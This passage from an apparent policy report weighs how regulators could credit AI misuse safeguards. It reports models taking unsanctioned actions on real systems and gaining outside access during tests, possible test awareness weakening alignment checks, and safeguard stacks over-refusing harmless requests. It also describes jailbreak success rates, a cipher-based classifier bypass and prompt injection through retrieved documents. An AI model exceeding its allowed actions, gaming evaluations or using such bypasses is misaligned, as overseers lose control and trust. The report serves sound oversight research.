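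Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation above 0.62, and none exceeded it by more than 0.026, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The safeguards still tended to fail on the same requests, but the experiment could not show that any two of them shared a weakness beyond what the requests and the attack would produce on their own. Among the pairs without the guard model, the difficulty of the requests explained about 71% of the correlation.

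| Protection on Vicuna-7B | Harmful requests that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| None | 74% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% |
| Best of the other six, alone | 65% |
| The other six together, as estimated from separate tests | 47% |
| The other six together, as measured | 57% |

The guard model provided almost all the protection. The other six safeguards together provided less than their separate results implied, so a developer who tested each one and combined the results would have overstated the protection.

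Even the guard model's result depended on the type of attack. A second kind of attack, using about a thirtieth as many attempts, succeeded 22% of the time against the bare model and 19% of the time against the guard. The comparison is slightly biased against the guard, because attacks on a safeguard started from prompts already tried on the bare model. But a regulator who had seen only the first test would have thought the guard stopped nearly everything.

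Together, the seven safeguards also refused 83% of the harmless requests that the benchmark pairs with the harmful ones, compared with 8% for the model alone.

The researchers repeated the work on Llama-2-7B, another 2023 model, which refuses more readily. Without safeguards, the main attack succeeded only about 15% of the time, which left too few successes to compare the pairs. The seven safeguards together stopped all 300 attempts but also refused all 500 harmless requests.

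These results may not apply to the much larger models and better safeguards that companies use now. The study also covered only single exchanges and one set of harmful requests. More fundamentally, correlation can be measured only when safeguards fail fairly often, so the method is least informative about the strongest safeguards, which are the most likely to deserve credit.

### Rules and models as checks on agents

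Yang's study is more encouraging about combining different kinds of safeguard. It tested checks on 1,119 actions proposed by AI agents, 560 of which should be blocked. One check applied 174 fixed rules to find dangerous patterns in the text of an action. The others were language models that judged the action.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected to be missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
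| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two language models in the table came from the same company, but pairs from different companies had a similar problem. This supports nuclear regulators' preference for backups that work differently over ones that only come from a different supplier.

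How well a check performed alone was a poor guide to what it added to other checks. The original rules caught some dangerous actions that groups of three language models had missed. After Yang added more rules, the rule check alone missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions. But the models already stopped every action that the new rules caught, so the new rules caught none of those that had got past the models and the original rules together.

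Yang's tests detected no correlation between the failures of rules and models, but that does not establish that they fail independently. On a set of scripts from another research team, their failures were about halfway between independence and complete overlap. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in areas they were not written for, such as cloud services. Most importantly, nobody was trying to get past the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

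### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai extend the argument to alignment techniques, which aim to give a model good goals, or at least make it behave well reliably, rather than to block its misuse. Suppose a developer uses ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

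Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that fakes good behavior. Three of the techniques are cheap to add to current training methods: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI system's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's outputs. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses would require a very different and more expensive way of building AI. Six of the seven could fail if a model generalized incorrectly from its training.

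Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It also shows less about joint failure than it may seem to, because they count a condition against a technique if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure. Two techniques could each fail 10% of the time under the same condition and still rarely fail together.

Alotaibi and Ahmed give a more general reason not to dismiss correlated layers. A second layer helps whenever it stops anything the first lets through. If one layer fails 10% of the time and another also fails in 80% of those cases, both fail 8% of the time. That is far worse than the 1% expected from two independent layers that each fail 10% of the time, but still better than the 10% from one layer alone.

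The reply is correct as arithmetic, and the programming experiments support it. But the benefit can be too small to matter. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of the weaker safeguards, running both safeguards in each pair at once. No pair let through fewer harmful requests than the better of its two safeguards had alone.

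## Which eligibility and verification rules could apply to AI safeguards?

Some of the safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested added no protection beyond what other safeguards already provided. A regulator that gave credit for AI safeguards would need eligibility rules to exclude weak ones. Banking, chemical and nuclear regulators already have such rules, and most of the rules have an equivalent that a regulator could check on an AI model.

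### Eight conditions

| Condition | Source rule | What a regulator could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding | The Basel Committee counts a guarantee only if the guarantor cannot cancel it | The developer has a legal duty to keep the safeguard on, and the system records every change to its settings |
| Specific | Under IEC 61511, a protective layer must address the accident in question | The developer names the harm, such as help with biological weapons, and tests against it |
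| Independent | The Basel Committee excludes collateral that weakens along with the borrower | The safeguard works even if the model would comply with the request |
| Survives the event | EPA counts a dike only if it would withstand whatever causes the spill | The safeguard still works against people who are trying to get around it |
| Disclosed | A bank that does not meet a disclosure standard gets no capital relief | The regulator has a full description, including known weaknesses, and the public has a summary |
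| Tested on a schedule | British guidance for fuel depots requires regular proof tests | Test requests go through every route to the model at fixed intervals |
| Judged by an outsider | A seller of credit protection may not decide alone whether a default has happened | Someone who does not profit from the model's release decides whether the safeguard passes |
| Credit ends on a lapse | Protection on a securitization stops counting if the seller's rating falls too low | Credit stops when the safeguard is off or someone finds a bypass, and returns after a repair |

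### Five safeguards

The next table applies these conditions to safeguards on a model that runs on its developer's own computers. "Part" means the safeguard meets the condition only in some cases, or would meet it only if a regulator added a rule. The ratings are rough judgments, and a particular developer's safeguard could do better or worse.

| Condition | Filtering of training data | Refusal training | Input and output classifiers | User vetting | Monitoring and account suspension |
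| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding | Pass | Part | Part | Part | Part |
| Specific | Pass | Part | Pass | Part | Part |
| Independent | Pass | Fail | Part | Pass | Part |
| Survives the event | Part | Fail | Part | Part | Part |
| Can be disclosed | Pass | Pass | Part | Pass | Part |
| Can be tested on a schedule | Pass | Pass | Pass | Part | Part |
| An outsider can judge it | Part | Pass | Pass | Part | Part |
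| A lapse would be visible | Pass | Part | Part | Part | Part |
| Overall | Mostly passes | Fails | Passes in part | Passes in part | Passes in part |

Developers filter training data before the model exists, so nobody can switch the filtering off later, and nothing has to operate during an attack. Data filtering is the only one of the five safeguards that counts as passive, although it is even more like reducing the hazard itself, as a chemical plant does by storing less chlorine. Its weakness is that a user can paste in the missing material, or an AI agent can find it online.

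A regulator should also avoid counting data filtering twice. If the filtering worked, the model will do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge, so the assessment of its capabilities already reflects the benefit. The Basel Committee forbids the same kind of double counting.

Refusal training is not passive, even though it is part of the model and needs no separate equipment, because the model has to recognize each dangerous request and attackers try to confuse that judgment. The safeguard also depends on the model it is supposed to restrain, much as Bank C's collateral depended on the borrower. If one failed condition rules out credit, as it did for Bank C, refusal training gets no credit by itself. It is still useful because it stops many casual attempts.

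Classifiers do better because they are separate from the model and can target one kind of harm. They get only "part" for independence because a classifier and the model it guards may make the same mistakes. Developers also have a reason to withhold some details from the public, since a list of what a classifier misses would help attackers.

Vetting a user does not depend on how the model behaves, but it fails if someone else gains access to the account. Monitoring usually acts after the model has answered, so it is better at stopping a long project than a single dangerous answer.

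If people can download the model, data filtering is the only one of the five safeguards that still offers much protection, though users can train the missing knowledge back in.

### A lapse that nobody could see

An incident at Anthropic shows why a classifier needs more than good test results. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the log of flagged requests.

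Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts. After excluding conversations from its own teams and from deliberate attack exercises, staff read all 62 remaining suspicious ones and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring about this gap, but Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it did not know about. It also raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low."

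The classifiers might have passed every test on Anthropic's ordinary service during those eleven months. A weekly test request through each route, including the contractors' platforms, would serve the same purpose as proof tests at fuel depots and would have revealed the gap within a week.

User vetting was weak on the same platforms. Outside vendors screened the contractors, and Anthropic admitted that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors. A few contractors also exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including one of Anthropic's most capable.

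Monitoring requests one at a time could miss someone developing a weapon through many requests that each look harmless, so the AI developer has to keep the requests and examine them together. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving toward keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models for this reason, which will displease customers whose data is not retained now.

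The developer also has to check enough of the traffic. The same post reports that Anthropic's monitor checked only 0.2% of one category of internal traffic. At that rate, the monitor would have an 18% chance of checking at least one request in a series of 100. Anthropic (2026) has published cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. These show that monitoring catches some attackers, but not how many it misses.

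### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a classifier lets through a fraction p of dangerous requests. The chance that it blocks all of n independent test requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, the chance that it blocks all of 3,000 requests is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees it block all 3,000 can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than 0.1%.

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

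| Test results | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 tests, no failures | About 10% |
| 300 tests, no failures | 1% |
| 3,000 tests, no failures | 0.1% |
| 3,000 tests, one failure | 0.16% |
| 3,000 tests, no failures found, but the grader overlooks one failure in five | 0.125% |

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, so 3,000 rewordings of one question count for much less than 3,000 different questions. It also assumes that the test requests resemble those the classifier will receive in use. This second assumption is reasonable for a pump, but it does not hold when someone chooses requests to get past the classifier.

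### Why the bound does not cover an attacker

Suppose the classifier misses every request written in one obscure cipher, and one in 100,000 dangerous requests normally uses that cipher. A random set of 3,000 tests has only a 3% chance of including it. The classifier will probably catch every test request, and the 0.1% bound on its miss rate will be correct for the usual mix of requests. But an attacker who discovers the cipher can use it for every request, and the classifier will miss them all.

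The bound limits the average failure rate over the requests that the tester sampled, but an attacker looks for the worst case, which may be far from the average. Adding random tests is an inefficient way to find that case, because the tester would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance of including this cipher once, and there could be other ciphers.

A more useful test is to hire teams to attack the safeguard and count each team, rather than each request, as one trial. If 30 separate teams all fail, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 10% on the chance that the next team succeeds. This holds only if the next team has similar skills, time and tools. Even this modest bound takes a lot of work to establish, and it does not cover what happens once a successful team publishes its method.

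A developer's claim about a safeguard should specify the attacker, for example by stating that no team of five specialists found a bypass in 200 hours. The NRC similarly uses a "design basis threat" to specify the kind of armed attack that a reactor must be protected against.

Current guidance has some similar requirements but sets no numbers. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure," which includes prompts designed to bypass them and retraining of the model. It also requires developers to describe each safeguard's limitations to the EU's AI Office. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published guidance asking developers to state what their misuse safeguards must achieve, gather evidence that they achieve it, and plan how to reassess them after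 release.

Clean test results are also weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests.

### Developers as their own judges

The developer knows its safeguards best but profits if they pass. It can also make honest mistakes that nobody else can notice. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company found these transcripts in August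 while collecting files for METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It deserves some credit for making the mistake public. The episode also suggests that outside review can help before the reviewer has read anything, because the company has to put its records in order.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic estimated that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developer's intentions, was low. In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to Anthropic's efforts to train good behavior.

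The review gives little reason to grant the safeguards regulatory credit, since a low-capability model would be fairly safe without them. A regulator that read only the conclusion might miss this and infer that the safeguards worked. A more capable model with the same safeguards would need a new argument for its safety.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider relying on the public report would have given the monitoring too much credit.

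METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. The review dealt with misalignment, so it is not evidence about how well classifiers stop people from misusing a model.

METR had drawn a similar distinction in May, when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk from an earlier model automating research was very low but found that the company's evidence did not establish this (METR, 2026). For instance, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no." METR agreed with the conclusion mostly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

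### How independent are outside evaluators?

METR's access has improved over the year. For its pre-release check of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR worked unpaid, had ten business days of access to the model, and let Anthropic review and edit the published summary (METR, 2026). In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions.

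Anthropic can still withhold evidence from the published version of an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A regulator could avoid having to do so by requiring the full evidence, as the NRC does, and keeping trade secrets confidential.

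SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR itself discloses the ties, and its published disagreements with Anthropic are reasonable evidence that they have not silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a bank cannot revoke its supervisor's authority.

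Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors paid by the developers they audit have a conflict of interest, just as rating agencies did when the issuers of mortgage securities paid them before 2008.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. An auditor could be financially independent if the client provided only a small part of its income, or if the regulator chose the auditor and set the fee. An auditor also needs a standard to check against. If developers continue to write their own standards, a good audit will mainly show that a company followed the standard it wrote.

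### Government institutes

Government institutes do not rely on developers for income, and some can draw on classified knowledge about weapons. However, Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' cooperation and has no regulation to enforce. The EU's AI Office has legal powers, but when the Code came out in 2025, the chairs of its safety chapter said the office would need many more technical experts and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

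A government tester can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default. Testers often have to remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, so they need safety rules of their own.

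The best arrangement is probably close to the one for reactors. The developer would produce the evidence, a public authority would set the standard and decide on credit, and private evaluators would supply expertise that the authority lacks.

### Putting the evidence in a safety case

A safety case sets out a main claim, its supporting claims, and the evidence for each. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured this way, with eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and others concern how far Anthropic could limit the harm from a misaligned model. The numbering helps a reviewer see whether the conclusion depends on weak capabilities or on strong safeguards.

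For a biological classifier, a simple safety case might claim that:

1. The classifier runs on every route to the model, as weekly tests confirm.
2. It blocked all of 3,000 varied test requests.
3. Ten expert teams, each with 200 hours, failed to find a reliable bypass.
4. If someone did find one, monitoring would probably detect its use within a week, and the developer could close it within a day.

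A reviewer can challenge each claim separately. The second claim supports a failure rate of at most 0.1% for ordinary misuse, and only the third concerns determined attackers. The fourth is likely to have the weakest evidence, because the developer must estimate how quickly it would notice something it has not yet seen.

The Code of Practice also requires a developer to list the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. For the classifier, these could include a published bypass, a more capable model, or the discovery of an unprotected route. A regulator that gave credit for the classifier could suspend that credit on the day one of these occurred.

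Safety cases can make a weak argument look rigorous, because the person who writes one is looking for reasons to approve the model. The fuel-tank studies after Buncefield had the same weakness.

A safety case for a single release can also miss what happens between releases. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents inside the companies. METR (2026) later concluded that, for misalignment, repeating such company-wide assessments looked much more promising than assessing one model at release. Repeated company-wide assessments are probably more promising for classifiers too, since Anthropic's eleven-month gap was on its contractors' platforms and did not come from a flaw in any one model.

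### Would fixed criteria go out of date?

Attackers and models change so quickly that a rule written today might reward the wrong safeguards in two years. Developers could also train a classifier to pass a fixed test without making the classifier much better at anything else.

Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations, makes a deeper version of this objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. On this view, evaluators should investigate and publish evidence for now, because setting a shared standard requires a better understanding of the risk. This is a strong argument against giving credit for alignment training. It applies less to a classifier, since a tester can at least define a dangerous request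 and check whether the classifier blocks it.

One reply is to fix the eligibility conditions and leave the tests open. A condition such as "the developer cannot switch the safeguard off at will" should still make sense when today's attacks are obsolete. EPA's general definition of passive mitigation has lasted for 30 years, though it covers equipment such as dikes, which have hardly changed in that time. However, general conditions leave more to the judgment of whoever applies them.

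Regulators can also plan to revise the rules. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter suggested regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. Two years looks too long to wait between revisions of the tests. Anthropic rewrote two of its capability thresholds in the six months between its first two risk reports, and by August its clearest evaluations could no longer detect improvements.

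Credit could instead expire after six months, or whenever the developer changed the model or the classifier. To renew it, the developer would have to show that the safeguard passed current tests, including tests against attacks discovered since the last approval. This would be expensive for a company that releases a new version every few weeks, so a regulator might accept a shorter set of tests for small changes. Publishing as much of the evidence as possible would let outside researchers point out when a test had become too easy.

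## How far should an AI safeguard's claimed effect be discounted?

Eligibility rules determine whether a safeguard counts at all. If it does, a regulator still has to decide how much of its claimed effect to believe. Suppose a developer says its classifier blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, and so cuts the risk a hundredfold. The regulator could accept that figure, reduce it to tenfold or ignore it. This choice need not affect the model's tier, but it matters when someone judges whether the model is safe enough to release.

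The older regimes suggest four ways to set the discount.

| Design | Precedent | Data it needs | Does the data exist for AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed table set by the regulator | Bank haircuts | A track record for each class of safeguard that holds across products | No |
| Standard factor per independent layer | LOPA | Proof that the layers fail independently, and that a typical layer earns the factor | Only for weak safeguards |
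| Case-by-case probability estimate | Nuclear PRA | Miss rates under attack, the number and persistence of attackers, and the harm they could do | Miss rates yes, the rest mostly expert judgment |
| No partial credit | EPA's worst case | Whether the safeguard passes or fails | Mostly |

### A fixed table

The Basel Committee can set one haircut for a whole band of bonds because similar bonds behave alike and have long price histories. A table of standard discounts for AI safeguards would work only if a given safeguard had roughly the same effect on different models.

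*NRT-Bench* (2026) suggests that a safeguard's effect on one model may not carry over to another. The benchmark tests attacks on AI agents that act as control-room operators. Under the same conditions, turning on one set of guardrails cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 mini by 16.7 percentage points but raised it by 9.8 points on Claude Haiku 4.5. One possible reason is that the guardrails checked structured output, such as requests for an action, while Claude put more of its harmful output in ordinary prose.

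Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar pattern with the safeguard that queries a model several times and takes a vote. On one set of attack prompts, the success rate on Vicuna fell from 76% to 54% with the safeguard. On Llama-2, with prompts found in the same way, it rose from 15% to 17%. A single table entry for the safeguard would greatly overstate its effect on Llama-2. The regulator could write a separate entry for each combination of safeguard, model and attack, but the table would then be little more than a list of test results.

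### A standard factor for each layer

In LOPA, analysts usually credit an ordinary layer with reducing risk by a factor of ten, and they multiply the layers' factors together. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) notes that when layers depend on each other, analysts should use another method, such as a fault tree.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies the same multiplication to AI, using invented detection rates. A user types an instruction meant to override the system's rules. The model refuses 60% of such attempts, an input classifier catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, get through. If the attacker instead hides the instruction in a document that the system retrieves, 42% get through the same three layers, mainly because the input classifier doesn't check the document.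 A standard factor would give the classifier the same credit in both cases.

Darapaneni and colleagues also explain why even the 6% may be too low. The same trick can get past two layers built on the same family of models, and two classifiers may both fail to read Telugu written in Latin letters.

### When two safeguards miss the same requests

If two safeguards face the same inputs, the probability that both miss a dangerous request is:

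p1·p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

Here p1 and p2 are the safeguards' individual miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is zero, only p1·p2 remains, the figure for independent safeguards.

If two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous requests and their misses are independent, 1% of those requests get past both, a hundredfold reduction. If the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, so the actual reduction is about eighteenfold rather than the claimed hundredfold.

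| Correlation (ρ) | Both miss | Total reduction | Contribution of the second safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 53-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 31-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 18-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 13-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10-fold | None |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two safeguards' failures removes almost half of the claimed reduction, and the loss is larger for better safeguards. If each has a miss rate of 1%, the combined reduction is 10,000-fold when their failures are independent, but only about 200-fold when the correlation is 0.5.

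A regulator could not assume one standard correlation for every pair of safeguards, because the highest possible correlation depends on their miss rates. If one safeguard misses 10% and the other 1%, ρ cannot exceed about 0.3. At that value, the weaker safeguard misses everything the stronger one misses and so adds nothing.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives a cautious rule for cases where nobody knows the correlation: assume that the safeguards together are only as good as the best one alone. For two safeguards that each miss 10%, that means a tenfold reduction. The paper also considers an event that disables every layer at once. If this has probability γ and the layers otherwise fail independently, the chance that all of them miss is at most:

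γ + (1 − γ)·p1·p2·p3 …

If γ is 1% and each layer misses 10%, three layers reduce the figure to 1.1%, and ten layers reduce it only to 1.0%. The developer can get below 1% only by reducing γ, for example by using layers that do not share training data or suppliers.

Both formulas describe safeguards that face a given set of requests. An adversary attacking the combined system can produce a different figure, because the adversary looks for requests that get past every safeguard, and one safeguard may change what the next one receives. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Llama-2, separate results for the six weaker safeguards implied that 1.3% of attacks would get past all six. When the attack targeted the six together, 6.3% succeeded. A regulator should therefore give credit for a combination only after someone has attacked that combination.

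### A case-by-case estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures a safeguard by how much extra time an attacker needs because of it. A hired team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long it spends getting past the safeguards. The developer then estimates how many potential attackers would spend that much time.

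Suppose an attack requires 100 answers from the model, and an attacker can use five a day, so the work takes 20 days. Getting past the safeguards adds 40 days, for a total of 60. If 40% of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 60, the safeguards cut the number of completed attempts eightfold. If 10% would persist for 60 days, the reduction is only fourfold.

The developer can pay a team to measure the 40 days. The estimate of the share of people who would persist comes from expert surveys, and nobody has good data to check it against. The method also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, although a published bypass might attract more. Clymer and colleagues call the method a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than having no model.

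*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the whole risk, mainly for cyberattacks, by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. Because data on actual harm from AI are scarce, the method also relies on experts, who may need up to a month of part-time work for a single model. The researchers tried replacing the experts with a language model, whose estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points depending on which of two similar benchmarks they were based on. The estimates were therefore consistent across the benchmarks, but they could still be wrong.

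The method leaves out the link between how likely an attack is to succeed and how many people attempt one, so it may understate the benefit of a safeguard that discourages attackers. It also probably understates the total risk when much of it comes from rare, very large losses, as it might with biological weapons.

### No partial credit

EPA gives a scrubber no credit in the worst-case scenario, however well it works. Applying the same approach to AI would need the least data, since the regulator would only decide whether a safeguard passed. But a classifier that missed 5% of dangerous requests might earn the same credit as one that missed 0.1%, so developers would have less reason to improve a safeguard that already passed. This approach seems best suited to alignment training, whose effect nobody can yet measure reliably.

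### Sudden failures

Bank haircuts grow with the square root of the holding period because prices drift, but an AI safeguard's effectiveness can drop suddenly when someone finds a bypass. A classifier that misses 1% of dangerous requests one day may miss nearly all of an informed attacker's requests the next, so the discount should depend on how long bypasses stay open.

Suppose attackers find a complete bypass twice a year, and the classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests the rest of the time.

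| Time to find and close each bypass | Share of the year with an open bypass | Average miss rate | Reduction in risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bypasses | 0% | 1.0% | 100-fold |
| One day | 0.5% | 1.5% | 65-fold |
| One week | 3.8% | 4.8% | 21-fold |
| 30 days | 16.4% | 17.3% | 6-fold |

Doubling the time it takes to close a bypass doubles the time attackers have to use it, whereas doubling the holding period raises a bank's haircut by less than half. The table also assumes that dangerous requests arrive evenly through the year. If attackers wait for a bypass, the reduction is smaller.

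Harm may rise more slowly than the miss rate. Clymer and colleagues simulated safeguards that suddenly stopped working altogether. Because an attack took a novice weeks or months, the risk stayed below the developer's limit for another three months, which left time to restrict access. The parameters were examples, and the researchers accept that this response would be too slow if someone could cause large-scale harm within days.

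### Expiry and re-testing

If credit expires on a set date, someone has to choose the date. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends asking developers to justify how long a safety case stays valid. It notes that the developer is itself working on capabilities that could undermine the case.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on an expert workshop, suggests updating estimates after events such as the arrival of a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, not only on fixed dates. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) instead proposes renewing certificates at a rate that matches how quickly each kind of evidence goes out of date. This suits gradual changes in how people use a model but, like a bank haircut, works poorly for sudden failures.

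*R-BED* (2026) proposes a register of what each piece of evidence depends on, such as the model, the prompts or the monitoring settings. After a change, the developer re-tests only if the change is large enough and affects one of these dependencies. Under Eslamimehr's stricter approach, approval covers an exact combination of model, prompt and tools, and any material change revokes it. The register seems more practical, but the developer may not know what a safeguard depends on, and a small change to a prompt could affect a classifier unexpectedly.

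### Incidents and floors

The Basel Committee doubles a bank's holding period after repeated disputes over collateral. A regulator could likewise base the discount for an AI safeguard on how long recent bypasses of the developer's safeguards stayed open. In the example above, a developer that usually took 30 days to close a bypass would get credit for a sixfold reduction, regardless of how its classifier scored in tests.

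This would give developers a reason to hide incidents, as EPA feared with one of its proposed conditions for Program 1. The regulator could discount a safeguard's claimed effect less for incidents that developers report themselves, and much more for those the regulator discovers.

A floor limits the harm if the discount is wrong. Some duties, such as reporting incidents and re-testing safeguards, could apply however good the safeguards were. The regulator could also cap the total credit. Eslamimehr's bound suggests that a developer that cannot show the chance of a shared failure is below 1% should not get credit for more than a hundredfold reduction.

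### Mehta's proposal

The closest attempt to copy the bank rules is by Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, published in July. It covers models that companies use internally and has three metrics:

- *Effective Compute-at-Risk* multiplies a model's training compute by scores from 0 to 1 for its autonomy and its reach.
- *Cumulative Red-Team Hours* counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access.
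- The *Alignment Robustness Score*, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

A model with poor results faces larger "buffers," such as network isolation, limits on its tools and independent audits.

In Mehta's example, three teams test a hypothetical model.

| Team | Hours | Independence weight | Access weight | Hours that count |
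| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company's own team, full access | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor, can retrain the model | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute, can only send requests | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The illustrative minimum for such a model is 1,000 weighted hours, so it fails despite 1,680 hours of testing.

Mehta compares the weighted hours to a volatility haircut, because a less-tested model leaves more uncertainty and needs larger buffers. The comparison is loose, since a haircut reflects how far a price might fall, while the hours measure the testers' effort and not what they found. A thousand hours that reveal ten bypasses count as much as a thousand that reveal none. Mehta accepts that a highly tested model is not always safer.

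The paper also calls the access weights "illustrative placeholders rather than calibrated constants." The choice of weights can decide the result. If the company's own team had an independence weight of 0.65 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,008 hours and the model would pass. A regulator could improve the access weights by giving similar teams different levels of access to one model and comparing how many bypasses they find per hour.

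Even rough weights could create useful incentives. An hour of the government institute's time would count two and a half times as much if the company gave the institute full access. The proposal also penalizes secrecy. Because the company in the example disclosed only part of what the model could do, the calculation uses the upper end of the plausible range for the model's autonomy and reach, which puts the model in the top tier.

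Effective Compute-at-Risk has two weaknesses. First, it lets containment lower a model's tier, since a model cut off from other systems has little reach. Mehta adds a small minimum reach score for capable models. In the example, even a fully autonomous model would need a minimum reach score of about 0.17 to stay in the top tier, above the best estimate of the example model's reach. Second, the autonomy and reach scores are relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. If a competitor releases a more autonomous system, the first company's score falls even though its model is just as dangerous.

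Mehta anticipates the objection that the metrics are estimates built on other estimates and could give false assurance, and replies that a pilot would test and calibrate them before anyone treated them as reliable measurements. That is a good reason to run the pilot, but not yet a good reason to reduce any developer's duties based on the scores.

### Working back from a limit

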